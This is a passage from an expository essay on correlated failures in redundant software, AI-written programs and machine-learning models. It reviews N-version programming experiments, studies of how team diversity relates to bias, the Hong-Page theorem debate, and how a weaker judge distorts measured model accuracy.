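Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that it doesn't follow. They imagined a large population of programmers who could each write a version, and picked versions from it at random. Let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of versions that fail on input $x$, which later writers call the difficulty of $x$. If $X$ is an input drawn at random from those the program will meet in use, the average failure rate of a version is

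$$p=\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)].$$

Now pick two versions separately. On any fixed input $x$, each fails with probability $\theta(x)$, and whether one fails has no bearing on the other. They both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2]=p^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

The last step follows from the definition of variance. If the versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be $p^2$ alone. Variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can arise is equally difficult. Otherwise, versions from teams that never communicate will still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

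For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and half of all versions fail on each of those while none fail on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.5%, so if failures were independent, two versions would both fail on $0.005^2$ of inputs, or 25 per million. But on the hard inputs, two versions both fail a quarter of the time, which gives $0.01\times0.25$, or 2,500 per million, a hundred times as many. This happens even though no developer copied another. When one version fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other version fails too rises from 0.5% to 50%.

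Voting doesn't help in this example, because a majority of three versions fails on half the hard inputs, as often as one version does. If only 10% of versions failed on each hard input, the majority of three would fail 2.8% of the time. If more than half failed, voting would make errors more frequent, as it does when most labellers hold a false belief.

Even small differences in difficulty between inputs matter when engineers want extreme reliability. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of versions in which the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. If the versions failed independently, a vote among five would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but in their model it cut the rate by only about two. A manager who assumed independence would commission five versions to get the failure rate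 below one in a billion, but would actually need seventeen.

Testing can't easily show that versions fail independently. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), engineers need about 4,600 failure-free tests to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, and ten times as many for once in 10,000. By the same rule, confirming that two versions fail together no more than once in a million uses would take about 4.6 million. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability levels that life-critical systems require.

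### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

The result changes if the versions come from different populations. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function. If one version comes from method $A$ and the other from method $B$, the same reasoning gives

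$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[\theta_A(X)\,\theta_B(X)]=p_A\,p_B+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two versions written by different methods then fail together less often than independence predicts. Suppose, as before, that 1% of inputs are hard for each method and that each hard input makes half of that method's versions fail, but that the two methods have no hard inputs in common. Two versions by different methods then never fail together, although independence predicts 25 joint failures per million inputs.

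But that is a demanding condition. If the two sets of hard inputs overlap by a fraction $s$, the versions fail together on $2{,}500\,s$ inputs per million, so joint failures are rarer than under independence only if the overlap is below 1%. Even an overlap of one half would halve the joint failures compared with complete overlap, which is a good reason to vary the method. But nobody knows in advance which methods have different weaknesses.

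Some products do seem to differ enough to fail in different ways. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes research on competing web servers and database systems that found very few failures in common. Their makers had not planned for the products to differ, and they had not worked from a shared specification.

### Twenty-seven programmers and a million tests

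Knight and Leveson ran the first experiment designed to test whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program. The program reads up to 100 points from a radar, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the project with one another but could consult any reference books.

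Each student got 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program, because using the same tests for all of them might have filtered out the faults they shared. They then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

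Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on only about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the versions had failed independently, at their individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

Every common fault that Knight and Leveson had identified by then appeared at both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't explain the shared mistakes. One of these faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another fail 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the job had been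 hardest.

But a shared misconception doesn't always cause shared failures. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its numbers. This mistake made each of their versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made versions fail together only eight times. Running developers' systems on the same cases is therefore a better way to measure shared failures than counting how many developers believe something false.

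About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson hypothesized that this may be because compilers and tests catch an individual's slips more easily than typical human misconceptions. If so, debugging leaves a larger share of common errors behind, as voting does with labels. Some individual slips still get through, though. One programmer typed the wrong variable in a single place, and the mistake went undetected in the 200 tests and then caused 1,297 failures.

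Voting still helped. The average group of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in the million, compared with 700 for the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one. But someone building one particular system may not get the average result, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

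### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, objected strongly, as did several of his former students. They blamed a casual classroom process and inadequate testing, and said a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. Almost five years after first reporting their result, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

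Knight and Leveson had a good answer to the complaint about quality, since their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, and the students had already done their own testing before then. The critics also said that their own experiment had reached a different result, because it had turned up only one identical pair among the 82 faults that six teams removed before acceptance. But programs can fail together without having similar faults, as Knight and Leveson had found when faults in quite unrelated places made programs fail on the same inputs. They could find no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether failures were independent.

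Another objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as a failure whenever most versions were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed. In that case there is no majority, so the system gives no answer instead of a false one. They replied that giving no answer is also a failure. Who is right depends on the job, since a railway signal can safely turn red when the system gives no answer, but an aircraft's controls have to keep working.

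The two sides also disagreed about how detailed a specification should be. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages, compared with six for the anti-missile program, and the critics thought that the larger task gave programmers more room to differ. Knight and Leveson argued that it gave them less, because many of those pages prescribed the algorithms. A detailed specification leaves less to misunderstand, but it also makes the programs more alike, and any mistake in it will appear in all of them.

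Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777, partly because they would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. This communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. If every program meets the same wrong requirement, voting among them cannot correct the mistake.

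The reply comes from one side of the dispute and quotes the other in fragments, but a later experiment supports its main point. A group led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. The critics' more practical claim, that a stricter process would produce fewer joint failures, remained open because nobody had run a controlled comparison. The programs were also short and written by students, so the size of the effect may well differ in industry.

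### The same experiment with coding agents

AI coding agents can write dozens of versions of a program for much less than it costs to hire 27 programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment using the original specification. They used 23 language models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

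Most of the accepted programs were excellent, and 27 never failed in a million tests. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Much of that 115 comes from one program that failed on 10,469 inputs, because its failures would often coincide with those of other programs by chance. The excess is clearer within each language. At least two programs failed together on 419 inputs in each of Python, Rust and Pascal, compared with about 24, 5 and 3 expected, respectively.

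Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, mostly the hard parts. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The specification was clear about this, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, the circle through them can be enormous, while a much smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter contains all three.

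Real ambiguity in the specification played a smaller part. Two other conditions involve an angle, and it is unclear from the specification whether programs should compare the angle itself or 360 degrees minus the angle. Both give the same result in exact arithmetic, but they can differ with the rounded comparisons that the programs had to use. Knight and Leveson had judged that none of the common faults they found came from the specification, which an earlier project had already helped to debug.

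Switching languages or agents did little to make programs fail on different inputs. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. The programmers in 1986 shared a specification and, within each university, a curriculum. Ron and colleagues list the equivalents for agents as the specification, overlapping training data and models that descend from one another. The experiment can't show how much each contributed, because no agent worked without them.

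Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The improvement was large but very uneven. The one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and other programs seldom failed on the same inputs, so a vote nearly always overruled it. No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs.

The shared fault was much harder to outvote. Eighteen programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs each. Suppose they all have a fault that affects the same 419 inputs. A randomly chosen program then fails on

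$$419\times\frac{18}{48}\approx157$$

of them on average. A random group of three contains at least two of the 18 about 31% of the time, so the average group fails on about 131. That is almost exactly the average that Ron and colleagues report. On this reading, voting removed practically all of the other 230 failures per program but only about a sixth of the shared ones.

A vote of all 48 programs would have removed the shared fault too, but only because most of them did not have it.

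### Twelve models and 224 problems

One specification is a narrow basis for a general claim. In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 problems from programming contests. The models wrote in five languages, under three kinds of prompt, and the researchers kept only programs that passed three basic tests. They then measured how much of the benefit that independence would bring was actually achieved by voting:

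$$\text{effectiveness}=\frac{\text{reliability of the vote}-\text{average reliability of its members}}{\text{reliability under independence}-\text{average reliability of its members}}.$$

Effectiveness was 0.43 for a group of three programs and 0.44 for a group of five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five, but it would have reached roughly 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, effectiveness fell to 0.24, which suggests that solutions from one model tend to share mistakes.

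Mixing models helped most, and mixing languages helped a little. Changing the prompt made hardly any difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. The pair of models whose failures overlapped least reached an effectiveness of 0.69 with five programs, so which models are combined can matter more than how many versions are used.

Different failures can also have the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem about how values connect on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake. They relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, without accounting for how the values were arranged.

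Effectiveness does not isolate such misconceptions, because it is calculated against what independent models would achieve if all the tests for a problem were equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's analysis predicts a shortfall whenever some tests are harder than others, even if the models have nothing else in common. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers partly allowed for differences in difficulty by analyzing ordinary and extreme inputs separately. About 66% of pairs of programs still failed together significantly more often than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on extreme ones.

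The twelve models were also well behind the best of 2026. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. A strong model may be reliable enough without voting. The most reliable mixed pair scored 0.97, while one of its members, GPT-OSS, scored 0.98 alone. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, none of the 11 accepted Codex programs failed. But voting is most attractive when nobody knows which answers are right, and a developer needs to know that to pick the best model.

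### What takes the place of the specification in machine learning

Teams that train models seldom work from one written specification, but they often share other things that serve a similar purpose, most obviously datasets. Suppose five companies separately train bird-recognition systems on the same public collection of photographs, nearly all taken in good light. All five systems will probably do badly at dusk, even if the engineers have never met and each wrote flawless code.

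A label scheme, the list of answers that labellers may choose from, can cause the same problem even when the photographs are varied. If the scheme has a label for "duck" but none for "goose", even careful labellers have to mislabel geese. Adding labellers won't help, because they are following the scheme correctly.

A benchmark, a standard set of test questions for comparing models, is more like the 200 entry tests than the specification. Knight and Leveson gave each program different tests so that the tests wouldn't filter out common faults. When a field has one popular benchmark, developers test their models on the same questions. They find and fix the faults it reveals, including common ones, but the benchmark doesn't prompt them to fix the faults it misses.

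Eckhardt and Lee's mathematics also applies to trained models, because it requires only that each case has some proportion of possible systems that fail on it. For models trained on a dataset $d$, the difficulty of case $x$ is $\theta_d(x)$, the proportion of those models that fail on it. If two teams use the same data, the variance of $\theta_d$ makes their models fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If the teams use different datasets, Littlewood and Miller's model applies, and how often the models fail together depends on the covariance between the two datasets' difficulties. A second collection of bird photographs from the same hobbyists, who shoot in sunshine, would do little to lower that covariance. Photographs from automatic cameras that also run at dusk might lower it much more.

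The sizes of the effects don't carry over to learned models. These experiments measured short programs with a few definite faults. When the researchers pooled all the versions, they found about four to ten times as many joint failures as independence predicts. A learned model can be slightly wrong about a great many cases, and we can't tell from the experiments what the ratio would be for it.

A deeper difference is that programmers work from a specification that states what counts as right. A programmer who gets the geometry wrong has departed from the specification, and a better program can expose the mistake. But when a model trained on geese labeled as ducks calls a goose a duck, its answer is correct by the standard it was trained on.

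Models can also share far more than programmers do. Two models may train on identical copies of the same text, or one may learn from the other's answers, whereas two programmers who read the same textbook remember it differently. But a student model sometimes filters out its supervisor's errors, which a program can't do with mistakes in its code. So the comparison with programmers could understate or overstate how often models fail together. To find out, a developer has to run the models on the same cases and check their answers against clean labels.

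## How a team's assumptions enter a model, and whether team make-up matters

An assumption that ends up in a model often starts as a sensible shortcut. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) quotes a developer who described training an image system on people in front of a white or contrasting background. That makes the task simpler, but the developer said the system would not, "for now", cope with a crowded shopping mall.

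### Five ways in for one assumption

Suppose a team takes the same shortcut in a phone app that turns sign language into text. The team and the numbers are hypothetical.

The assumption enters when the team writes in its problem statement that the app should "identify the sign that the person in the video is making". This wording assumes that the video contains one person who stands out clearly. Nobody questions it, because everyone at the meeting pictures the same sort of video.

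Then the team chooses its data. It invites volunteers to a studio and films 9,800 clips against a white wall, which is cheap and keeps the lighting constant. Some volunteers also send in a total of 200 clips from home, with patterned wallpaper and children walking past.

Labellers have to write down each sign and discard any clip in which the hands are hard to make out. They follow this rule carefully and discard 180 of the 200 home clips, which removes most of the evidence that the assumption is false.

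The objective is to make as few errors as possible on the clips that remain. If a fraction $q$ of them have busy backgrounds, the average error is

$$E=(1-q)\,E_{\text{plain}}+q\,E_{\text{busy}}.$$

Here $q$ is 20 in 9,820, or about 0.2%. A model that gets every busy clip wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, so a small improvement on the studio clips helps more. If the labellers had discarded all the home clips, $q$ would be zero and the objective would not depend on how the model handles busy backgrounds.

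Finally, the team decides what to test. It holds back a tenth of the clips for testing, and only about two of those clips have busy backgrounds. The app scores 97% and the team releases it. People then try to use it in cafés, where busy backgrounds are common.

Correcting only one of these decisions may achieve little. If a colleague brings in 1,000 clips from cafés, the labelling rule will remove most of them. But a test filmed in cafés would reveal the problem even if the team had changed nothing else, though it would not fix the model.

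The developer who said "for now" knew about the limitation, but it could become a blind spot if nobody writes the shortcut down and the people who remember it leave. De Souza Santos and colleagues call warning signs of this kind "bias smells", after "code smells", which are patterns in a program that may indicate a deeper problem. They list six: oversimplified conditions, unbalanced data, unsuitable measures of success, unsystematic testing, too little thought about how users differ, and a homogeneous team.

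### What the claim about homogeneous teams requires

A homogeneous team is unlike the other five signs, because it is not a fault in the work. The claim that such teams build blind spots into their models needs four things to be true:

1. People who are alike share more assumptions than people who are not.
2. Those assumptions affect what the model gets wrong.
3. The team's own checks miss the resulting errors.
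4. Someone different would notice the errors, and the team would act on it.

There is good evidence that a team's checks can miss its errors, including KataGo's trouble with rings and the faulty anti-missile programs that passed 200 tests. But neither case has much to do with who was on the team.

It is less clear that people from different backgrounds make different assumptions, since students at two universities made the same mistakes in the anti-missile program. But most of those mistakes were in geometry, which many people find hard whatever their background. Assumptions about an app's users may depend more on a person's life experience.

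"Alike" can also mean several things. Team members can have similar backgrounds, such as the same gender or nationality, or they can have the same training, incentives or tools, including datasets and pretrained models. Five engineers from five countries have different backgrounds, but they may have taken the same course, work for the same bonus and start from the same video model. A deaf engineer would add a different background, and a linguist would add different training. Paying someone to find failures would change the incentives, and buying footage from another source would change the tools.

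### Four hundred engineers and one prediction task

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested the effects of data and of programmers in one experiment. They had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of facts found in a job application. Each algorithm then made predictions for 20,000 new people, and the researchers compared the resulting 8.2 million predictions with real scores from an international survey of adult skills.

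The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- One group got training data that represented the population properly.
- A second got biased data and no warning.
- A third got the biased data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- A fourth got the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for an unrepresentative sample.

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call the biased data a "dataset of convenience" in their registered plan for the experiment, also titled *Biased Programmers?*. The dataset over-represented people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths, and the selection worked against women. Engineers in every group knew that their grade or prize depended on accuracy, which the researchers measured on a representative sample. The researchers also varied the rewards at random. For example, some students had to reach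 a higher accuracy to pass, and some could earn more extra credit.

To look for discrimination directly, the researchers had the algorithms assess pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender. They also gave the engineers a test meant to detect unconscious associations between gender and careers.

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it put in more effort and responded more to the rewards. Extra work presumably seems more worthwhile when the data is good enough for that work to improve the predictions.

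Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women, belonged to minorities or had low scores on the unconscious-bias test wrote less biased algorithms. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, and this was clearest for gender. Men's errors were more likely to be correlated with other men's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's.

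The reminder made algorithms more accurate, mainly by reducing scattered errors, but had little effect on bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

### How equally biased engineers can still improve a team

It may seem odd that women's algorithms were no less biased than men's and yet improved the average. The explanation is that bias and correlation are different properties of errors. Bias is an error in a consistent direction. Suppose every engineer's algorithm predicts women's scores too low by $b$ points on average, and that its errors for individual women scatter around that with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scattered parts of two engineers' errors. If the team averages the two predictions, the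 mean squared error is

$$b^2+\sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

If $b=6$ and $\sigma=8$, which are again invented numbers, one engineer alone has a mean squared error of $36+64=100$. Averaging two men's predictions lowers it to 84 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions lowers it to 68 if their errors are uncorrelated. The mixed pair does better even though the woman's algorithm is as biased and as accurate as the man's.

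The $b^2$ term is the same in every case. A mixed team of any size would still predict women's scores six points too low, because everyone learned from the same unrepresentative file. An engineer who suspects that people are missing from a dataset cannot tell from the dataset what those people would have scored.

VentureBeat's *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias* reports that individuals were about equally biased whatever their race or gender, and that men were more likely to make the same errors as one another. Its headline misstates these findings.

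On homogeneous teams, the experiment supports the idea that people who are alike make similar errors, but it doesn't establish why. The researchers assigned data and rewards at random, but they could not assign gender, so the men may have made similar errors because they had taken similar courses or preferred the same software. The engineers also worked alone, and the researchers formed "teams" afterwards by combining their predictions. Members of a real team usually build one model together, and their discussions may spread a mistake or correct it.

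### What the experiment left out

About 80% of the engineers were taking a university machine-learning bootcamp. They did the task as graded homework and had a median of eight months' work experience. The original plan included 200 hired developers, but the experiment had only 60 freelancers, who averaged almost four years of experience.

Using students as participants limits some findings more than others. Experienced engineers might be more likely to follow technical guidance, so the guide's poor results may be due more to the participants' inexperience than to the guide itself. Students on one course also share teachers and methods, which could make their errors more alike than they would be in industry. The finding that biased data produces biased predictions depends less on experience, since even an expert can't recover information that a sample doesn't contain.

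The lack of a difference between groups is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, roughly 20 people spread over four groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in how they worked.

A more serious limit is that the researchers had already made most of the decisions through which a team's assumptions enter a model. They chose the problem, the data, the scores to predict and the test, so the engineers decided only how to turn the data into predictions. In a company, people on the team choose the "dataset of convenience" and decide that it is good enough. The experiment shows that the choice of data matters more than who writes the code, but it can't show whether a different team would have chosen better.

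### What practitioners say about their teams

Interviews can reveal those earlier decisions. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people who worked on four AI projects at a large software company in Brazil and Portugal. The projects were a sign-language translator, predictive models for an oil and gas company, language models for education, and a face-recognition system that guides a lipstick applicator for people with disabilities.

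Participants said diverse teams notice more. In one case, a team had treated accessibility as a side issue until a deaf colleague's presence led it to rethink how people would interact with its system. Another participant said that having someone from the deaf community on the project "completely changed the way we worked". A third described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin. Others said mixed teams questioned designs that treated men's experience as the default.

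De Souza Santos and colleagues identify six roles for diversity from such accounts: spotting bias from more perspectives, encouraging empathy, countering discrimination, making decisions more inclusive, combining expertise, and acting as a general safeguard. These overlap a good deal. The stories about particular colleagues are more informative than the categories because they describe what changed and at what stage. They suggest that a person with the right experience can change the problem statement and the data, neither of which the engineers in the prediction experiment could change.

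The study of bias smells reaches similar conclusions, but it doesn't count as separate confirmation because the two papers almost certainly draw on the same interviews. Both report 25 interviews on the same four projects, between the same dates in June and July 2024, with exactly the same mix of genders, jobs and experience. The study of bias smells also used the company's internal chat groups and some testing documents.

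The interviews can't establish how often diverse teams catch errors that other teams miss, because the researchers did not compare the finished models and had no matched set of homogeneous teams. Some of the statements are also general opinions rather than observations. For example, one participant said that a team without diversity is more likely to produce biased work, which is the claim in question.

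Participants may also have said what they thought they ought to say. The interviewer knew who they were, and the interviews dealt with fairness, which most people want to be seen to support. Nobody mentioned conflict or tension in diverse teams, though other research has found both. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge these problems. Another problem, which better interviewing would not solve, is that people can describe only the blind spots their team eventually discovered.

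### A small experiment on choosing features

In March 2026, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues published *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, a controlled study of an early decision, which features to build. Working in pairs, 54 software students discussed 24 proposed features of an AI system for approving loans and gave each one a priority from 1 (do not build) to 4 (build now). Eight features promoted fairness, eight put it at risk and eight were neutral. One of the risky features would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

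The researchers paired the students at random and asked about sexual orientation only afterwards, on a private form. In 13 pairs at least one person was LGBTQ, and in 14 neither was.

| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse | Non-diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Risky features rejected, out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given top priority, out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Both combined, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
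| Clear mistakes (rejecting a fair feature or giving a risky one top priority) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The diverse pairs each rejected about one more risky feature, but they gave top priority to fewer fair ones. The difference in clear mistakes is tiny. The 13 diverse pairs made about 28, and the 14 pairs they were compared with made about 32. Two more mistakes by a single diverse pair would have given the diverse pairs the higher average. Magalhães and colleagues considered the sample too small for statistical tests, so their title is much too confident.

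The result for risky features is still worth following up, because it concerns a kind of error that a team could prevent before collecting any data. A larger study would have to rule out other explanations. For example, the volunteers may have been unusually interested in fairness, and the two sets of pairs may have differed in ways other than sexual orientation.

### Hong and Page's theorem

Many people who argue for diverse teams cite a mathematical result rather than studies of teams. Lu Hong and Scott Page published it in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), and it has since appeared in a brief to the US Supreme Court about diversity in the armed forces. Page's explanation, in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004), is that the best problem solvers tend to think about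 a problem in similar ways, so a group of them may get stuck in the same place.

A small example from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, makes the idea concrete. A problem has four possible answers, and each solver either improves an answer or leaves it alone:

| Starting answer | Its value | Solver 1 gives | Solver 2 gives | Solver 3 gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
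| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

If all four starting answers are equally likely, solver 1 averages a value of 0.75 and the others average about 0.69. Two copies of solver 1 still average 0.75, because they get stuck at the same answer. But solvers 1 and 2 together always reach the best answer. For example, starting from a, solver 1 moves to b, solver 2 then moves to c, and solver 1 moves to d.

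Solver 3 is as able as solver 2 and also differs from solver 1, but adding it to solver 1 doesn't help, because both get stuck at b. A different solver is useful only if it can make progress where the others can't.

The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, that solvers never make an answer worse, and that for every answer short of the best, some solver can improve it. It also assumes that one solver is better on average than every other. Solvers in a group take turns improving an answer until none of them can improve it further. Hong and Page draw solvers at random from an unlimited supply of copies of the solvers. With probability one, there are numbers $N_1\le N$ such that a random group of $N_1$ solvers beats the $N_1$ best individual solvers from a larger random pool of $N$.

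### Thompson's criticism and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that this theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She illustrated the proof with six solvers and a die, where each throw picks one solver. A group picked by 50 throws will almost certainly include all six solvers, who together always find the best answer. The best 50 picks from 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, who sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares a group that includes every solver with a group of copies of the best one. Employers can't hire copies of one person, so Thompson concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring.

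She also found that Hong and Page had mistakenly left out a condition that different answers must have different values. Without it, the solvers can all stop short of the best answer.

Hong and Page had also run a computer simulation that doesn't need large numbers of copies. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They arranged 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random height from 1 to 100, with greater heights representing better answers. Each solver had three different numbers between 1 and 12, and moved that many steps along the ring whenever that led to a higher point. Over 1,000 rings, groups of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, while groups of the nine best individual solvers reached 92.53. The random group did better 97.6% of the time.

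Thompson had reproduced a version of this result too, but disputed the explanation. When she built groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median random group. She attributed the random groups' success to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms.

Defenders of the theorem have answered some of this criticism. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn calls Thompson's objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but values her discussion of randomness. Grim and colleagues say that the missing condition is easy to add, and that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. So the corrected theorem is true and the simulation works, but Thompson is still right that the theorem gives no guidance on hiring.

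Grim and colleagues add a more damaging objection, which is that the "best" solvers on one ring are merely lucky because the heights are random. In one run, all of the top nine used the numbers 4 and 12, but on the next two rings none of the top nine used either. Real experts do well on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers made neighbouring heights similar, so that skill could carry over from one ring to another, groups of experts typically beat diverse groups. Reijula and Kuorikoski also repeated the original work in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022). They concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

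The theorem has a further problem as an argument about blind spots, because it doesn't cover colleagues who disagree about what counts as a better answer. Romaniega points out that every solver must judge answers by the same value function, which means the whole group recognises an improvement as soon as one member finds it. A team with a blind spot lacks this ability. If the sign-language team judges every proposal by its score on studio clips, it will reject a suggestion to train on café clips because the change will look useless or even harmful.

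### Which differences help

The evidence favours combining people and tools that make different mistakes, particularly on the cases that the rest of the team gets wrong. Demographic diversity can help to provide this, but it is an unreliable substitute.

The best evidence concerns data, which is one of a team's tools. Cowgill and colleagues assigned data to programmers at random, and it affected bias more than any characteristic of the programmers did. Changing the tools can also make errors less alike. In the experiments with AI-written programs, mixing models reduced shared failures more than changing the prompt did.

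The evidence on developers' backgrounds supports a smaller claim than people usually make. Mixing genders made the combined predictions more accurate, but no group wrote less biased code. The interviews suggest that background matters most when it brings knowledge of the relevant cases. A deaf colleague knows where and how people sign, so she could tell the sign-language team that its studio clips are unrepresentative, but she may have no such advantage on a model of an oil refinery.

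Technical guidance reduced bias among the engineers who understood it, which suggests that having one colleague who knows how to correct a biased sample could be valuable. Higher rewards worked better when engineers also had better data, but Cowgill and colleagues did not test teams whose members had different goals, such as a team in which one person earns a bonus for breaking the model.

The value of variety also depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) reports earlier findings that diversity matters more than individual ability when groups estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for hard technical problems. These findings fit the prediction experiment, in which averaging helped. They also suggest that a team shouldn't expect a diverse group of novices to find a subtle fault in its training code.

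How a team organises its members may also matter. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) reports simulations in which groups did best when people with different abilities worked side by side. But when people differed in what they knew, groups did better in the long run if those with similar knowledge worked together, because this preserved the variety of knowledge in the whole group. This gives the sign-language app's team a reason to have people outside the engineering group film the test clips before they absorb the engineers' idea of a normal video. The simulations are too abstract to show how separate the two groups should be.

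## What happens when the judge is less able than the model or shares its errors

Even if outsiders film the test clips for a sign-language app, a judge has to decide whether the app read each sign correctly. The judge can be a person, a set of automatic tests or another model. A judge that recognizes fewer signs than the app will sometimes reject correct answers, and one that misreads the same signs in the same way will accept the app's mistakes.

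### A hundred questions and a weaker judge

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. The judge has no answer key, so it answers the questions itself, gets 80 right, and passes each of the model's answers that matches its own.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 76 (passes) | 14 (rejects) |
| Model wrong | 4 (rejects) | 4 with the same wrong answer (passes), 2 with different ones (rejects) |

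The judge passes 80 of the 100 answers, giving a measured accuracy of 80%. The true accuracy is 90%, because 4 of the passed answers are wrong and 14 of the 20 rejected answers are correct. A developer who tried to fix the rejected answers would mostly be training the model to abandon correct ones.

The two kinds of mistake push the score in opposite directions. If $w$ is the fraction of questions on which the model and the judge share a wrong answer, and $a$ is the fraction on which only the model is right, then

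$$\text{reported accuracy}-\text{true accuracy}=w-a.$$

Here the difference is $0.04-0.14=-0.10$. If the two fractions were equal, the reported score would be correct even if the judge had marked many answers wrongly.

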